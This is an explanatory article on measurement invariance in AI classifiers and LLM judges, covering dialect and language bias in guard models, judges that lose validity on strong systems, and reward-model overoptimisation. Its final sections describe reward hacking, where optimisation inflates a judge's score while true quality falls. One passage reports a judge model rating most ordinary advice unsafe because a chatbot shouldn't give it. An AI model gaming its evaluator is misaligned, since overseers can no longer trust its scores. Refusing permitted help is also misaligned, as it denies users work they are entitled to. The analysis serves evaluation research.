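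These proofs assume normal distributions and a straight-line relationship between trait and score, which a classifier whose scores bunch near 0 and 1 would violate. *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) corrects a reversed inequality in the original paper and generalizes the main result. In the general version, the chance of a flag only has to rise with the trait, and the groups' trait distributions only have to share the same shape, drawn from a broad family.

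They also compare the result with two 2017 papers better known in AI, one by Kleinberg and colleagues and one by Chouldechova. Those papers show that if error rates are equal across groups, flags will be right more often in the group where harm is more common. For example, suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones in both groups. Its flags will be right 90% of the time in a group where half the posts are harmful, but only 50% of the time in a group where a tenth are.

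A platform might instead check whether a score predicts the same outcome in each group, for instance whether human reviewers uphold the same share of removals among posts that score 0.8. Psychometricians call this predictive invariance. As Borsboom and colleagues explain, Roger Millsap showed in 1997 and 2007 that if the groups differ in the trait, a test can't have both measurement and predictive invariance under the standard factor model, except in unusual cases. Sočan showed that equal scores can imply different trait levels when the groups' averages differ. A developer could make a classifier pass the predictive check by giving one group's posts higher scores than equally harmful posts from the other group.

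A gap in false positive rates therefore isn't enough to show that the classifier treats equally harmful posts differently. The auditor also needs to compare flagging rates among posts at the same level of harm, as the odds ratio method does. The gap still matters to the people affected, because group B loses twice as large a share of its harmless posts as group A. Borsboom and colleagues prefer to define an unbiased test by measurement invariance, but they don't think it settles whether using the test is fair. One remedy they suggest is to make the test more reliable near the cutoff. If human review reduced false flags on borderline posts from 30% to 10%, the two groups' false positive rates would fall to 5.5% and 7%.

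### Dialects of English

The best-known evidence on dialect dates from 2019. Sap and colleagues trained models on widely used hate speech datasets, and the models were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets (described in Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*). Davidson and colleagues found a gap in the same direction with classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. These overall rates don't show how the classifiers treated equally offensive tweets. But Sap and colleagues also found that annotators were less likely to call the same tweet offensive if they were told its likely dialect, so the human labels used to train and test classifiers depended partly on what the annotators knew about the writer.

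*How AI Fails* (2025) compared a toxicity model's false positive rates at every cutoff. At all but the most extreme cutoffs, the model flagged a larger share of harmless text in African American English than in standard American English. The choice of cutoff therefore doesn't explain the gap, but the gap could still arise if a larger share of the harmless African American English texts were borderline.

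Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) dealt with that problem in *Not Safe for All* by using matched pairs. They took 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful prompts for image generators, had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five English dialects, and ran every version through three text filters. The table shows some of the results.

| Filter | Dialect | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
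| NSFW-T | Standard American | 15.6% | 71.6% |
| NSFW-T | African American | 32.4% | 88.1% |
| NSFW-T | Chicano | 43.8% | 76.1% |
| NSFW-T | Jamaican | 8.0% | 73.2% |
| LatentGuard | Standard American | 3.8% | 37.3% |
| LatentGuard | African American | 8.1% | 52.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Standard American | 0.2% | 30.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | African American | 0.1% | 26.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Jamaican | 0.2% | 25.4% |

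For African American English, NSFW-T's average score rose by 0.14 on harmless prompts and 0.13 on harmful ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, as it would with a higher intercept. For Chicano English, the average rose by 0.23 on harmless prompts and 0.05 on harmful ones, so the filter separated the two less well, as it would with a lower slope. The smaller rise on harmful prompts may be partly because they already score close to the maximum.

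LatentGuard treats matched prompts differently depending on dialect. In African American English, it catches more harmful prompts than in standard English but also raises more false alarms. Kim and colleagues describe it as over-flagging harmful prompts in dialect, but flagging a harmful prompt is the correct decision. OpenAI's filter, by contrast, misses more harmful prompts in dialect, although it missed 70% of them even in standard English.

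To check whether the filters were just reacting to unfamiliar text, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did, as measured by a separate language model. The typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by no more than about 0.4 points, so unfamiliar text alone does not explain its reaction to dialect. Typos alone did account for 2.8 points of the 4.6-point drop in detection that OpenAI's filter showed on Jamaican English.

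The main weakness is that no native speakers checked the translations. An automatic check that translated the prompts back into standard English found little change in meaning. However, the harmless prompts in Chicano English had an average similarity of 0.61 to their originals, where 1 means identical. That is only slightly above the 0.56 average for two different standard prompts of the same type. No other dialect's harmless prompts differed so much from their originals, and the largest bias was on these Chicano English prompts. NSFW-T dates from 2022 and LatentGuard from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about newer guard models.

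Kim and colleagues also trained new classifiers of the same type as NSFW-T. When the training data was only in standard English, the false positive rate on dialect prompts differed from the rate on standard English prompts by an average of 11.5 points. When dialect made up 1% of the data, the gap was about 0.1 points. The test prompts came from the same translation process as the training prompts, so the gap would probably be harder to close this way for real speech.

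### Eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in October 2026: a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models, which are language models trained to screen conversations with chatbots. The guard models were Qwen3Guard in two sizes, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and PolyGuard, with 7 billion.

The hateful test cases contained no slurs or profanity. The harmless ones resembled hate speech but had a different purpose, such as quoting an insult to condemn it. Each language had about 140 hateful cases, and the guard models also scored at least 418 harmless ones. The researchers measured how well a system separated hateful from harmless cases by the probability that it scored a random hateful case higher than a random harmless one, which would be 0.5 by guessing. The native-speaker annotators gave only yes-or-no labels, so the researchers averaged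 their accuracy on hateful cases and their accuracy on harmless cases, which is equivalent for such labels.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Hate missed | Discrimination | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | Hate missed | Discrimination | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| French | 30.3% | 12.1% | 0.80 | 63.0% | 5.0% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
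| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 0.78 | 65.4% | 5.5% | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 0.80 | 61.2% | 5.7% | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 | 69.0% | 15.9% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 | 56.7% | 40.0% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system performed reliably worse than the annotators. Three of the four exceptions were guard models in French, where the annotators had labelled 55% of the harmless cases hateful. The standard is unusually high in English, because the English test set kept only cases on which most annotators agreed with the official label. But the systems also performed reliably worse in 46 of the 50 combinations in other languages.

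The systems failed in different ways. The word list's performance depended on how many words it contained in each language. It flagged 53% of harmless cases in English, but in Arabic it flagged only 4% and missed every hateful case. The toxicity classifier typically scored harmless cases at 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, although the cutoff was 0.5 for both. As a higher intercept would predict, it flagged more harmless cases in Portuguese than in French (58% vs. 42%) and missed fewer hateful ones (25% vs. 54%). Separate cutoffs would bring these error rates closer together but wouldn't make the classifier useful, because its discrimination was only 0.52 to 0.64 across the eleven languages.

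The guard models' main problem in Arabic and Hindi was that they separated hateful from harmless cases poorly. The larger Qwen3Guard scored 0.59 in Arabic and 0.80 in Mandarin. Native speakers wrote or checked separate cases for each language, but harder Arabic cases are unlikely to explain the gap, because annotators did about equally well in both languages. The same model flagged fewer harmless cases in Hindi than in any other language, so an audit of false positives alone would rank Hindi speakers as the best served, even though the model missed 77% of the hate in Hindi.

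Average discrimination was higher in the large Qwen3Guard than in the small one, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages was also wider. Discrimination rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi, while the average across the other nine languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

Some gaps in error rate between languages are no larger than chance would produce. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a classifier had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, the highest and lowest measured rates would still differ by an average of 9.2 points with 100 cases per language, and by 4.6 points with 400. Reliably detecting one language with an error rate 10 points higher than the rest requires about 200 cases per language, and detecting a 5-point difference requires about 800. Many of the cases share a template, which raises these numbers.

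This weakens their conclusion that PolyGuard both over-flags and under-protects Arabic more than almost any other language. The evidence for under-protection is good. But PolyGuard's false positive rate was 12.3 points higher for Arabic, the highest, than for Hindi, the lowest, and chance alone would produce a gap of about 12.6 points. The data therefore don't show that PolyGuard over-flags Arabic more than other languages.

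Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems judge mostly by vocabulary and surface form. For Arabic and Hindi, a system that understood little of the language would produce similar results. They argue that systems should instead recognise harmful behaviour, such as asking a child to keep a secret, but didn't test one that does. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops such systems, though they tested none of its products.

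The researchers also used the guard models outside their intended task, which is to screen requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. They gave the models hateful statements as if a user had sent them to a chatbot. A model could reasonably flag a quoted insult in that setting, so the high false positive rates may not carry over to ordinary use.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) tested guard models on a task closer to their intended one. Their report, *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, promotes their company's own chip and guard models. They used F1, which combines the share of harmful texts a model catches with the share of its flags that are right. For Qwen3Guard with 4 billion parameters, average F1 on users' prompts was 89.9 in English and 88.3 across French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese. For Llama Guard 4, it fell from 75.8 to 56.3. F1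 depends on how common harmful texts are, so scores from different test sets aren't strictly comparable. But both models were tested on the same texts, and Qwen3Guard's small drop suggests that the texts in other languages weren't much harder. The comparison didn't include Arabic or Hindi.

### Different kinds of harm and different criteria

A classifier's accuracy also depends on the kind of harm. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark unrelated to the PolyGuard model, tested 19 guard systems on violations of more than 150 published safety policies. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the cybersecurity violations but only 3% of violations of the EU's data protection law. If users of one language mostly ask about malware and users of another mostly ask about personal data, a classifier's overall detection rate will differ between the two languages even if it detects each kind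 of violation equally well in both.

LLM judges have a similar problem. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, May 2026) tested six judges with yes-or-no questions about chatbot responses. The questions covered six criteria, including safety, refusal, helpfulness and cultural sensitivity. One set of 300 responses gave advice or made decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and another set of 56 dealt with violence, crime and similar topics. Google Translate produced versions in French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi.

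Pairs of judges agreed 92% of the time on whether an English response about violence or crime was safe, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60. For advice, they agreed 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give it at all. This disagreement is about what "safe" means, so more ratings wouldn't resolve it. Even for violence and crime, agreement depended on the criterion, with an alpha of 0.90 for refusal and 0.03 for cultural sensitivity.

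Comparing one judge's verdicts on translations of the same response comes closer to a test of invariance. Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts matched across languages 95% of the time for violence and crime, with an alpha of 0.80, and 87% of the time for advice, with an alpha of 0.46. GPT-4o mini's verdicts on advice matched every time, but only because it labeled every response safe in every language.

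Agreement between judges also varied by language. For violence and crime, alpha on the safety question was 0.60 in English and 0.42 in Telugu, though raw agreement was nearly the same. Poor translations could explain some of that difference. The published figures for advice are identical in French and Farsi on all six criteria, which looks like a copying error, so neither set is reliable.

These figures don't show whether a judge is stricter in one language. In one example, Gemini called an English original safe but called its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings, which the original also lacked. Counting the changes in each direction would help show whether this is a pattern. If 40 of the 300 advice verdicts changed between English and Hindi, an even split would suggest noise, while 38 changes from safe in English to unsafe in Hindi would suggest that the judge is stricter in Hindi.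 Deciding which verdicts were right would still require expert labels, which the study didn't collect.

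## When a judge becomes less valid as the trait itself rises

A tester can compare groups named in advance, such as languages, dialects and model families. But a judge can also become less valid as the trait it measures increases, so that it scores strong answers less accurately than weak ones, whoever wrote them. This is a particular risk when the judge scores AI systems, because they keep improving after the developer has tested the judge.

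In the straight-line model from factor analysis, each unit of the trait adds the same number of points to the score. Suppose instead that a unit adds 0.8 points for ordinary answers but only 0.2 for very good ones. Two strong systems one unit apart then differ by 0.2 points. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 and the judge scores one answer from each system, the better answer gets the higher score 59% of the time, compared with 83% if a unit still added 0.8 points. Detecting the difference as reliably as in that case would take 16 times as many answers.

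Larger errors at high levels can have a similar effect. If the slope stays at 0.8 but the standard deviation of the errors rises to 2.4, the better answer again wins only 59% of the time. But the average gap between the two systems is still 0.8 points, so scoring more answers solves the problem if the errors are random. With a flatter slope, scoring more answers only gives a more precise estimate of a 0.2-point gap.

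At least four things can cause this loss of validity, and they call for different remedies.

| Cause | What happens at high trait levels | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale ceiling | Good and excellent cases both get the top score | Scores pile up at the maximum, and a harder criterion separates them again |
| Central tendency | The judge avoids the top score | Top scores are rare, and the weakest cases score too high |
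| A judge less able than the system it judges | The judge marks correct work wrong, or misses errors | A finer scale doesn't help, but giving the judge the correct answer does |
| Optimisation against the judge | Cases gain features that please the judge without being better | Optimised cases outscore other cases of equal quality |

### Why a falling correlation proves little

The usual evidence that a judge fails on strong systems is that its scores correlate less well with human ratings there. But the correlation also depends on how much the cases vary:

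r = slope × SD(trait) / √(slope² × SD(trait)² + SD(error)²)

If a judge's scores have a slope of 0.8 on the trait, an error SD of 0.6 and a trait SD of 1, their correlation with the trait (r) is .80. In roughly the top tenth of a normal distribution, the trait SD is only about 0.4, so r falls to .47 even with the same slope and errors. Psychometricians call this range restriction. If the slope also fell to 0.2 among these cases, r would be .13. A drop in the correlation could therefore come from range restriction, a lower slope, or both.

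A stable correlation doesn't rule out a drop in the slope either. If the slope falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in a group whose trait SD is 2, r is still .80. Testers should compare unstandardised slopes, meaning the points gained per unit of the trait, because standardising the slope in each group would just give the correlation again.

Errors in the reference measure can still make a judge's slope look different across groups when it is the same. Suppose the trait has an SD of 1 in a broad mix of systems and 0.4 among the newest systems. The judge's slope is 0.8 in both groups, but the expert ratings that stand in for the trait have an error SD of 0.3. The estimated slopes will be 0.73 and 0.51, because the same amount of error lowers the slope more when the trait varies less. If each answer has two independent expert ratings, the tester can estimate the ratings' reliability in each group, here .92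 and .64. Dividing each estimated slope by that group's reliability brings both back to 0.8.

### The selection theorem as a test

Meredith (1964), in *Notes on Factorial Invariance*, proved that if a factor model holds in a population, one set of loadings describes every subgroup selected from it, including a group of top cases, under two conditions. The selection must not act directly on the observed scores, and it must not remove a dimension of variation from the data. If every case in the top group had the same trait level, for example, there would be no trait variation from which to estimate a loading.

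The 1964 proof builds on an earlier theorem by Lawley about straight-line relationships. *A note on invariance in three-mode factor analysis* (Bloxom, 1968) states the assumption explicitly for a related model. The scores must have a straight-line relationship with the selection variables, with the same scatter throughout.

Meredith's 1993 paper extends the result to intercepts and error variances. If the average score and the scatter of scores at each trait level don't depend on a selection variable, selecting on that variable can't change them, even if the variable is unobserved. In causal terms, according to Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues' *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (2023), selection has to work only through the traits that the criteria share, not through anything specific to one criterion.

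To test a judge with the theorem, the tester divides the cases into low, middle and high groups using an outside measure of the trait, such as expert ratings, then runs a multi-group factor analysis of the judge's scores on the separate criteria. If the straight-line model holds at every level, the groups will differ in their average level of the trait and in how much it varies, but the loadings and intercepts will be equal across groups.

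Suppose an essay judge has a loading of 0.8 and an intercept of 3.5 on all four criteria, but its loading on argument falls to 0.2 once the trait exceeds 1. At a trait level of 1, the expected argument score is 4.3. Above that level, it is 4.3 + 0.2 × (trait − 1), or 4.1 + 0.2 × trait. In a group of essays that are all above 1, the analysis will find an argument loading of 0.2 and an intercept of 4.1. A tester who looked only at the higher intercept might conclude that the judge was lenient towards strong essays, even though the expected argument score for an essay at 2 is 4.5, compared with 5.1 if the loading had stayed at 0.8.

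The outside measure is essential because selecting cases by the judge's own score lowers the slope. With the numbers from the correlation example, the slope among the top tenth of cases by the judge's score would be 0.29, even though the judge's slope is 0.8 everywhere. Many of those cases reached the top because errors raised their scores, and the cases with a lower trait level needed larger errors to get there. The same problem arises when a judge is tested only on the leaders of a table it produced.

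Expert ratings can also violate the condition. If the experts and the judge both overrate long essays, some essays will be in the high group because of their length, and the loadings may differ for that reason. Random errors in the expert ratings do less harm, but they put some ordinary essays in the high group, which makes the flattening look milder than it is.

Psychologists have run this kind of comparison on people. *Measuring Domain-Specific Knowledge* compared results on a knowledge test between an unselected sample and a sample selected for high fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Constraining the loadings and intercepts to be equal across the two samples worsened the model's fit slightly on some indices, but not enough to reject their equality. Fluid intelligence is related to knowledge but distinct from it, so selecting on it probably restricted the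 range of knowledge less than selecting on knowledge itself would have.

### Letting the loadings change gradually

Dividing cases into three groups discards information, and the result can depend on where the tester draws the lines. Moderated nonlinear factor analysis avoids this by letting the parameters change continuously with an outside variable z, such as the expert rating:

score = (ν₀ + ν₁ × z) + (λ₀ + λ₁ × z) × trait + error

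Here ν₀ and λ₀ are the intercept and loading when z is zero, and ν₁ and λ₁ are the changes in each per unit of z. If λ₀ is 0.8 and λ₁ is −0.2, the loading falls to 0.2 at a z of 3. The error variance can also depend on z, usually through an exponential function so that it can't become negative. This lets the tester distinguish a lower loading from noisier scores.

The trait's mean and variance must also depend on z. Otherwise the model will treat the truly higher trait levels of highly rated cases as a change in the intercepts. The trait must also vary among cases with the same z, for the same reason that it must vary within each group.

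The formula assumes that the loading changes at a steady rate. It would poorly fit a judge that works well up to a certain level and then suddenly fails, so the tester should also look at separate groups or add a term for z². Some criteria must also keep the same loading and intercept throughout to serve as anchors.

### When every criterion flattens together

If the slope falls on every criterion at once, no criterion is left to serve as an anchor, and a test based only on the judge's scores will pass. Suppose the expected score on criterion j is

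νⱼ + λⱼ × g(trait)

where g is a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens, and is the same for every criterion. Now define a new trait, trait* = g(trait). The expected score becomes νⱼ + λⱼ × trait*, which is a straight line with the same intercept and loading at every level. Because g always rises, each value of the old trait corresponds to exactly one value of the new one, so criteria that were related only through the old trait are related only through the new one. The judge's scores therefore fit an invariant model perfectly, and more cases wouldn't reveal the problem.

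In the essay example, suppose all four slopes fall to 0.2 above a trait level of 1. The new trait above that level is 0.75 + 0.25 × trait. With the original loading and intercept, the predicted score is 3.5 + 0.8 × (0.75 + 0.25 × trait), or 4.1 + 0.2 × trait, which matches what the judge produces. Essays at 1 and 3 are two units apart on the real trait, but the analysis estimates them at 1 and 1.5. The tester would conclude that the judge works at every level and that the best essays are much alike.

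An increase in error is easier to find, because stretching or squeezing the trait scale doesn't change the scatter of scores around the line. It would show up as unequal error variances, provided that the errors on different criteria were independent. But an LLM judge's errors are more likely to be shared, since a judge that gives nearly the same score on every criterion will tend to become less accurate on all of them together.

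Only evidence from outside the judge can reveal a common flattening. If experts place two groups of strong essays two units apart and the judge's scores put them only half a unit apart, the judge compresses the top of the scale relative to the experts. But the experts' scale may be uneven too, and so may an objective measure such as the share of tasks solved, where scores bunch up near 100%.

The tester can avoid depending on the trait's units by showing the judge and some independent experts the same pairs of essays, some from the bottom of the range and some from the top. If the experts agree with one another on 85% of the pairs at both levels, while the judge agrees with them on 80% at the bottom and 55% at the top, then the judge is worse at picking the better essay at the top, and the experts are not. Changing the units can't explain that difference, because it doesn't change which essay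 is better.

### Clock drawings and the ends of the scale

The most direct evidence comes from a dementia screening test in which patients draw a clock face and doctors score the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had four language models score 597 such drawings, with about 100 at each level according to human scores. This balance makes it possible to compare the models' scores with an outside measure, the human scores, at every level of the trait.

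GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, about the same as an image model trained specifically for the task (91%). But it gave a score of 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a human score of 0. Of the 100 drawings with a human score of 5, it scored 60 as 4 and only 22 as 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet showed the same pattern more strongly.

Zhang and colleagues call this central tendency. They point out that GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and to 22 that deserved a 5. They conclude that the model can give top scores but avoids them, and that perception isn't the problem.

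GPT-5 seems to have been unable to tell perfect clocks from slightly flawed ones. If it had recognised perfect clocks but been reluctant to give a 5, it would have given few 5s, mostly to perfect clocks. Instead, it gave 5s about equally often to both kinds. Reluctance explains the bottom of the scale much better. GPT-5 gave a 0 to 35% of the drawings that deserved one and to only 2% of those that deserved a 1, so it could evidently see the difference but set a very strict standard for a 0. A new cutoff could correct for that strictness, but it couldn't separate perfect clocks from slightly flawed ones, because the scores don't distinguish them.

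Changing the prompt affected the two ends differently.

| Prompt for GPT-5 | Average error | Drawings deserving 0 that got 0 | Drawings deserving 5 that got 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| With 30 scored examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Without medical terms | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

The examples more than doubled the share of perfect drawings that got a 5. This suggests that at least part of the problem was that the judge lacked a clear standard for a 5. To confirm this, we would also need to know how many drawings that deserved a 4 got a 5 once the examples were added.

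Some compression is inevitable on any scale with ends. A drawing that deserves a 5 can only get the right score or a lower one, so even a judge with random errors will appear to pull scores towards the middle. Errors in the human scores have a similar effect. The specially trained image model is a useful control: GPT-5 made errors towards the middle on 34.0% of drawings, compared with 25.6% for the image model. But GPT-5 also made larger errors overall, and the image model had learned from the same kind of human scores that the test used. The two models' overall slopes differed by only 0.049, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero. The loss of validity is therefore clearer at the ends of the scale than along the scale as a whole.

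Compression can also cover a much wider range of scores. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a 2024 test in which GPT-4 used a 1–10 scale to score answers to questions about meetings. Its scores fell into only three distinguishable groups, corresponding to human scores of 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. GPT-4 could therefore separate an answer that humans scored 2 from one they scored 3, but not a 6 from a 10. This is the pattern of a flattening slope, though GPT-4 is long outdated. For hate speech, Sachdeva and Boudol found a different problem at the high end, where language models' thresholds on the most severe items followed no clear order.

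### Judges that know less than the systems they judge

The score a judge gives can even fall as the trait rises. For example, a developer might grade other systems against the answers of a judge that gets 80% of yes/no questions right. The example assumes that systems weaker than the judge are right only on questions the judge gets right, and that stronger systems are right on all of those questions and some others.

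| System's true accuracy | Score using the judge's answers |
|---|---|
| 70% | 90% |
| 80% | 100% |
| 85% | 95% |
| 95% | 85% |

A system's score rises one point for each point of true accuracy until the system is as accurate as the judge, then falls one point for each further point, because the system loses credit whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that such a judge ranks all systems more accurate than itself in reverse order. The judge's validity therefore depends on the level of the trait it measures, and a test on weaker systems would not reveal this.

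Real systems don't fit these assumptions so neatly. Dorner and colleagues used answers from Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to rank the ten best models of July 2024. The resulting ranking was badly out of order but not reversed. Even a judge whose verdicts are correct 90% of the time for every system can overestimate or underestimate a system's accuracy by up to 10 points, so in the worst case it could misrank two systems whose accuracies differ by up to 20 points.

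Human labels on a random sample of each system's answers can correct these averages, just as a sample of human-marked essays can correct a judge's average strictness. The corrected averages are unbiased even if the judge is badly biased. But the correction is itself uncertain, which limits how many human labels the judge can save. If r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, then at best n human labels combined with the judge are as informative as n / (1 − r²) human labels alone.

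Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the system's answers, r² is at most 0.5, so adding the judge is at best equivalent to doubling the number of human labels. For example, suppose the system and the judge are each right 90% of the time. Even if the judge catches every wrong answer, it also rejects one in nine right answers, so half of the answers it rejects are right. Then r² is 0.44, and 1,000 human labels with the judge are as informative as 1,800 without it. In experiments with the flagship models of 2024, the gain rarely exceeded twofold, and did so only when the judges were assessing weaker models.

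This limit concerns a judge's usefulness, which can fall even if the judge treats right and wrong answers the same way at every level. Suppose it always accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones. The human labels are then worth 2.8 times their number for a system that is right half the time, 1.6 times for one that is right 90% of the time and 1.3 times for one that is right 95% of the time. The judge is the same in each case, but a better system's answers vary less because nearly all of them are right, which is range restriction again. The doubling limit is therefore not evidence that judges become less valid as systems improve, but the reversed ranking is.

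The limit doesn't apply if judging is much easier than doing the task, as when a program can check a solution that was hard to find. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, using it can make the labels as useful as up to four times as many labels without it.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained nine judges to pick the correct one of two answers to an olympiad-style maths problem. The training answers came from weak models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems. All nine judges were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on answers from stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%.

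The judges were also seeing an unfamiliar kind of answer, which may explain part of this apparent trait-dependence. Singh and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, and eight of nine judges trained on strong models' answers did worse on weak ones. On average, the judges lost 3.6 points going from weak answers to strong ones and 1.6 points going from strong to weak. If unfamiliarity has the same effect in both directions, it accounts for about 2.6 points of the 3.6-point drop, and only about 1 point comes from strong answers being harder to judge. Even that point may reflect the problems rather than the answers, because each pair needed one right and one wrong answer from the same model, and strong models get harder problems wrong.

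Retraining the judges on the stronger models' answers raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points, which also suggests that unfamiliarity was the main cause. New questions were often a bigger problem than stronger models. Nearly all the judges did worse, by up to 10.2 points, on questions that weren't in their training data.

Some judges do worse at the low end of the trait. In Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues' *Judging the Judges* (2024), judges used supplied correct answers to mark nine models' responses to 400 trivia questions. Most ranked the better models well but had difficulty separating the poorer ones. A judge given the correct answer doesn't need as much knowledge as the model it marks, which largely removes one cause of failure at the high end. But the study covered only nine models, and the poorer ones may have been closer together in ability.

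### Hard questions and close answers

Much of the evidence that people cite for judges failing concerns difficulty, which is different from the level of the trait. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) contains 350 pairs of answers to hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one right and one wrong. The premise was that a model that answers a question correctly only some of the time will also struggle to tell which of its answers is correct. Judges saw each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as errors. Many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing.

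By spring 2026, the best judges had nearly perfect scores on the benchmark. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, against 66.7% for GPT-4o. They left out ties and took a single verdict per pair, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, but the gap between the old and new judges is far too large for the scoring rule to explain.

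Their results also show that easy material can hide a judge's weakness. On MT-Bench, an older set of human preferences between chatbot answers, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with people almost as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro did (84.1% against 84.9%). On JudgeBench, Llama scored 66.4%, 30 points behind Gemini.

The poor results of 2024 and the good ones of 2026 don't show whether validity depends on the trait, because every pair contains one right and one wrong answer. Correctness has the same two levels throughout, and only the difficulty of the questions is unusual. To test whether validity depends on the trait, researchers would need answers to the same questions at several levels of quality, and would check whether the judge's slope was flatter between the upper levels. The recent scores also come from answers that GPT-4o wrote in 2024, so they don't show that a current judge can assess the strongest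 current systems. Tan and colleagues' method could, however, produce new pairs from any model.

Judges also become less consistent when the answers are close in quality. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judges six answers to each of 650 questions and had them compare every pair in both orders. In the easy version, the answers came from six models ranging from the tiny Llama 3.2 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the hard version, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges were about three times as inconsistent in the hard version, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 failed to keep the same preference in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases.

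A judge with a constant slope would also do worse here. With a slope of 0.8 and an error SD of 0.6, it picks the better of two answers 83% of the time if they are one unit apart and 59% of the time if they are a quarter of a unit apart. A judge whose slope had fallen to 0.2 would also be right 59% of the time on answers one unit apart. The results therefore don't show whether judges fail because the answers are good or because they are close in quality. Feng and colleagues could test this by adding a third version in which all six answers came from Llama 3.2 1B. If judges were just as inconsistent there, closeness in quality would be the more likely cause.

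The distinction hardly matters for some uses. In reinforcement learning, a judge often has to rank several answers from one capable model, so inconsistency on answers of similar quality is a practical problem whatever its cause.

### Answers optimised to please the judge

Optimisation changes which answers the judge scores. Choosing the highest-scoring answer out of 100, for example, selects directly on the observed score, which the selection theorem's conditions rule out. Even a good judge will overrate the winner. In the running example, with a slope of 0.8 and a correlation of .80, answers that score two standard deviations above average are only 1.6 standard deviations above average in quality. This shortfall is regression to the mean. Such random errors slow the gain in quality but don't reverse it.

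However, a judge's score can keep rising after the trait it is meant to measure has started to fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers to score highly on one of the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the answer it scored highest out of many. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and then fell.

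For picking the best of many answers, they found that the true score followed a simple curve:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from those of the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the imitation. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, it peaks at d = 5 and is 2.1 at both d = 3 and d = 7. The imitation scores the answers at d = 7 higher than those at d = 3, although their true scores are equal.

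This breaks Meredith's original definition of invariance, with lightly and heavily optimised answers as the two groups. Optimisation pressure, rather than a high level of the trait, makes the judge less valid here. An expert's excellent answer might get an accurate score, while a mediocre answer optimised to score well with the judge gets an inflated one. A tester who looked only at high-scoring answers could easily confuse the two cases. Comparing optimised and unoptimised answers of equal quality on a reference measure would separate them.

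This study used another model as the true standard, so the exact curve may not hold for human judgments. But training can enlarge a flaw that was hard to see beforehand, as Demir and colleagues' experiments with race and gender showed. A check on answers from the untrained model would have found little wrong.

### Levels that no test case reaches

All of these methods need cases at the trait levels in question. Suppose the test answers range from −2 to 1 on the trait, and two judges behave identically over that range. Above 1, one judge keeps its slope of 0.8, while the other's slope falls to 0.2 or becomes negative. Both judges produce the same test data, so no analysis can tell them apart, however many answers the tester collects from that range. Extending the fitted line above 1 assumes that the slope stays the same, which is what the test was supposed to check.

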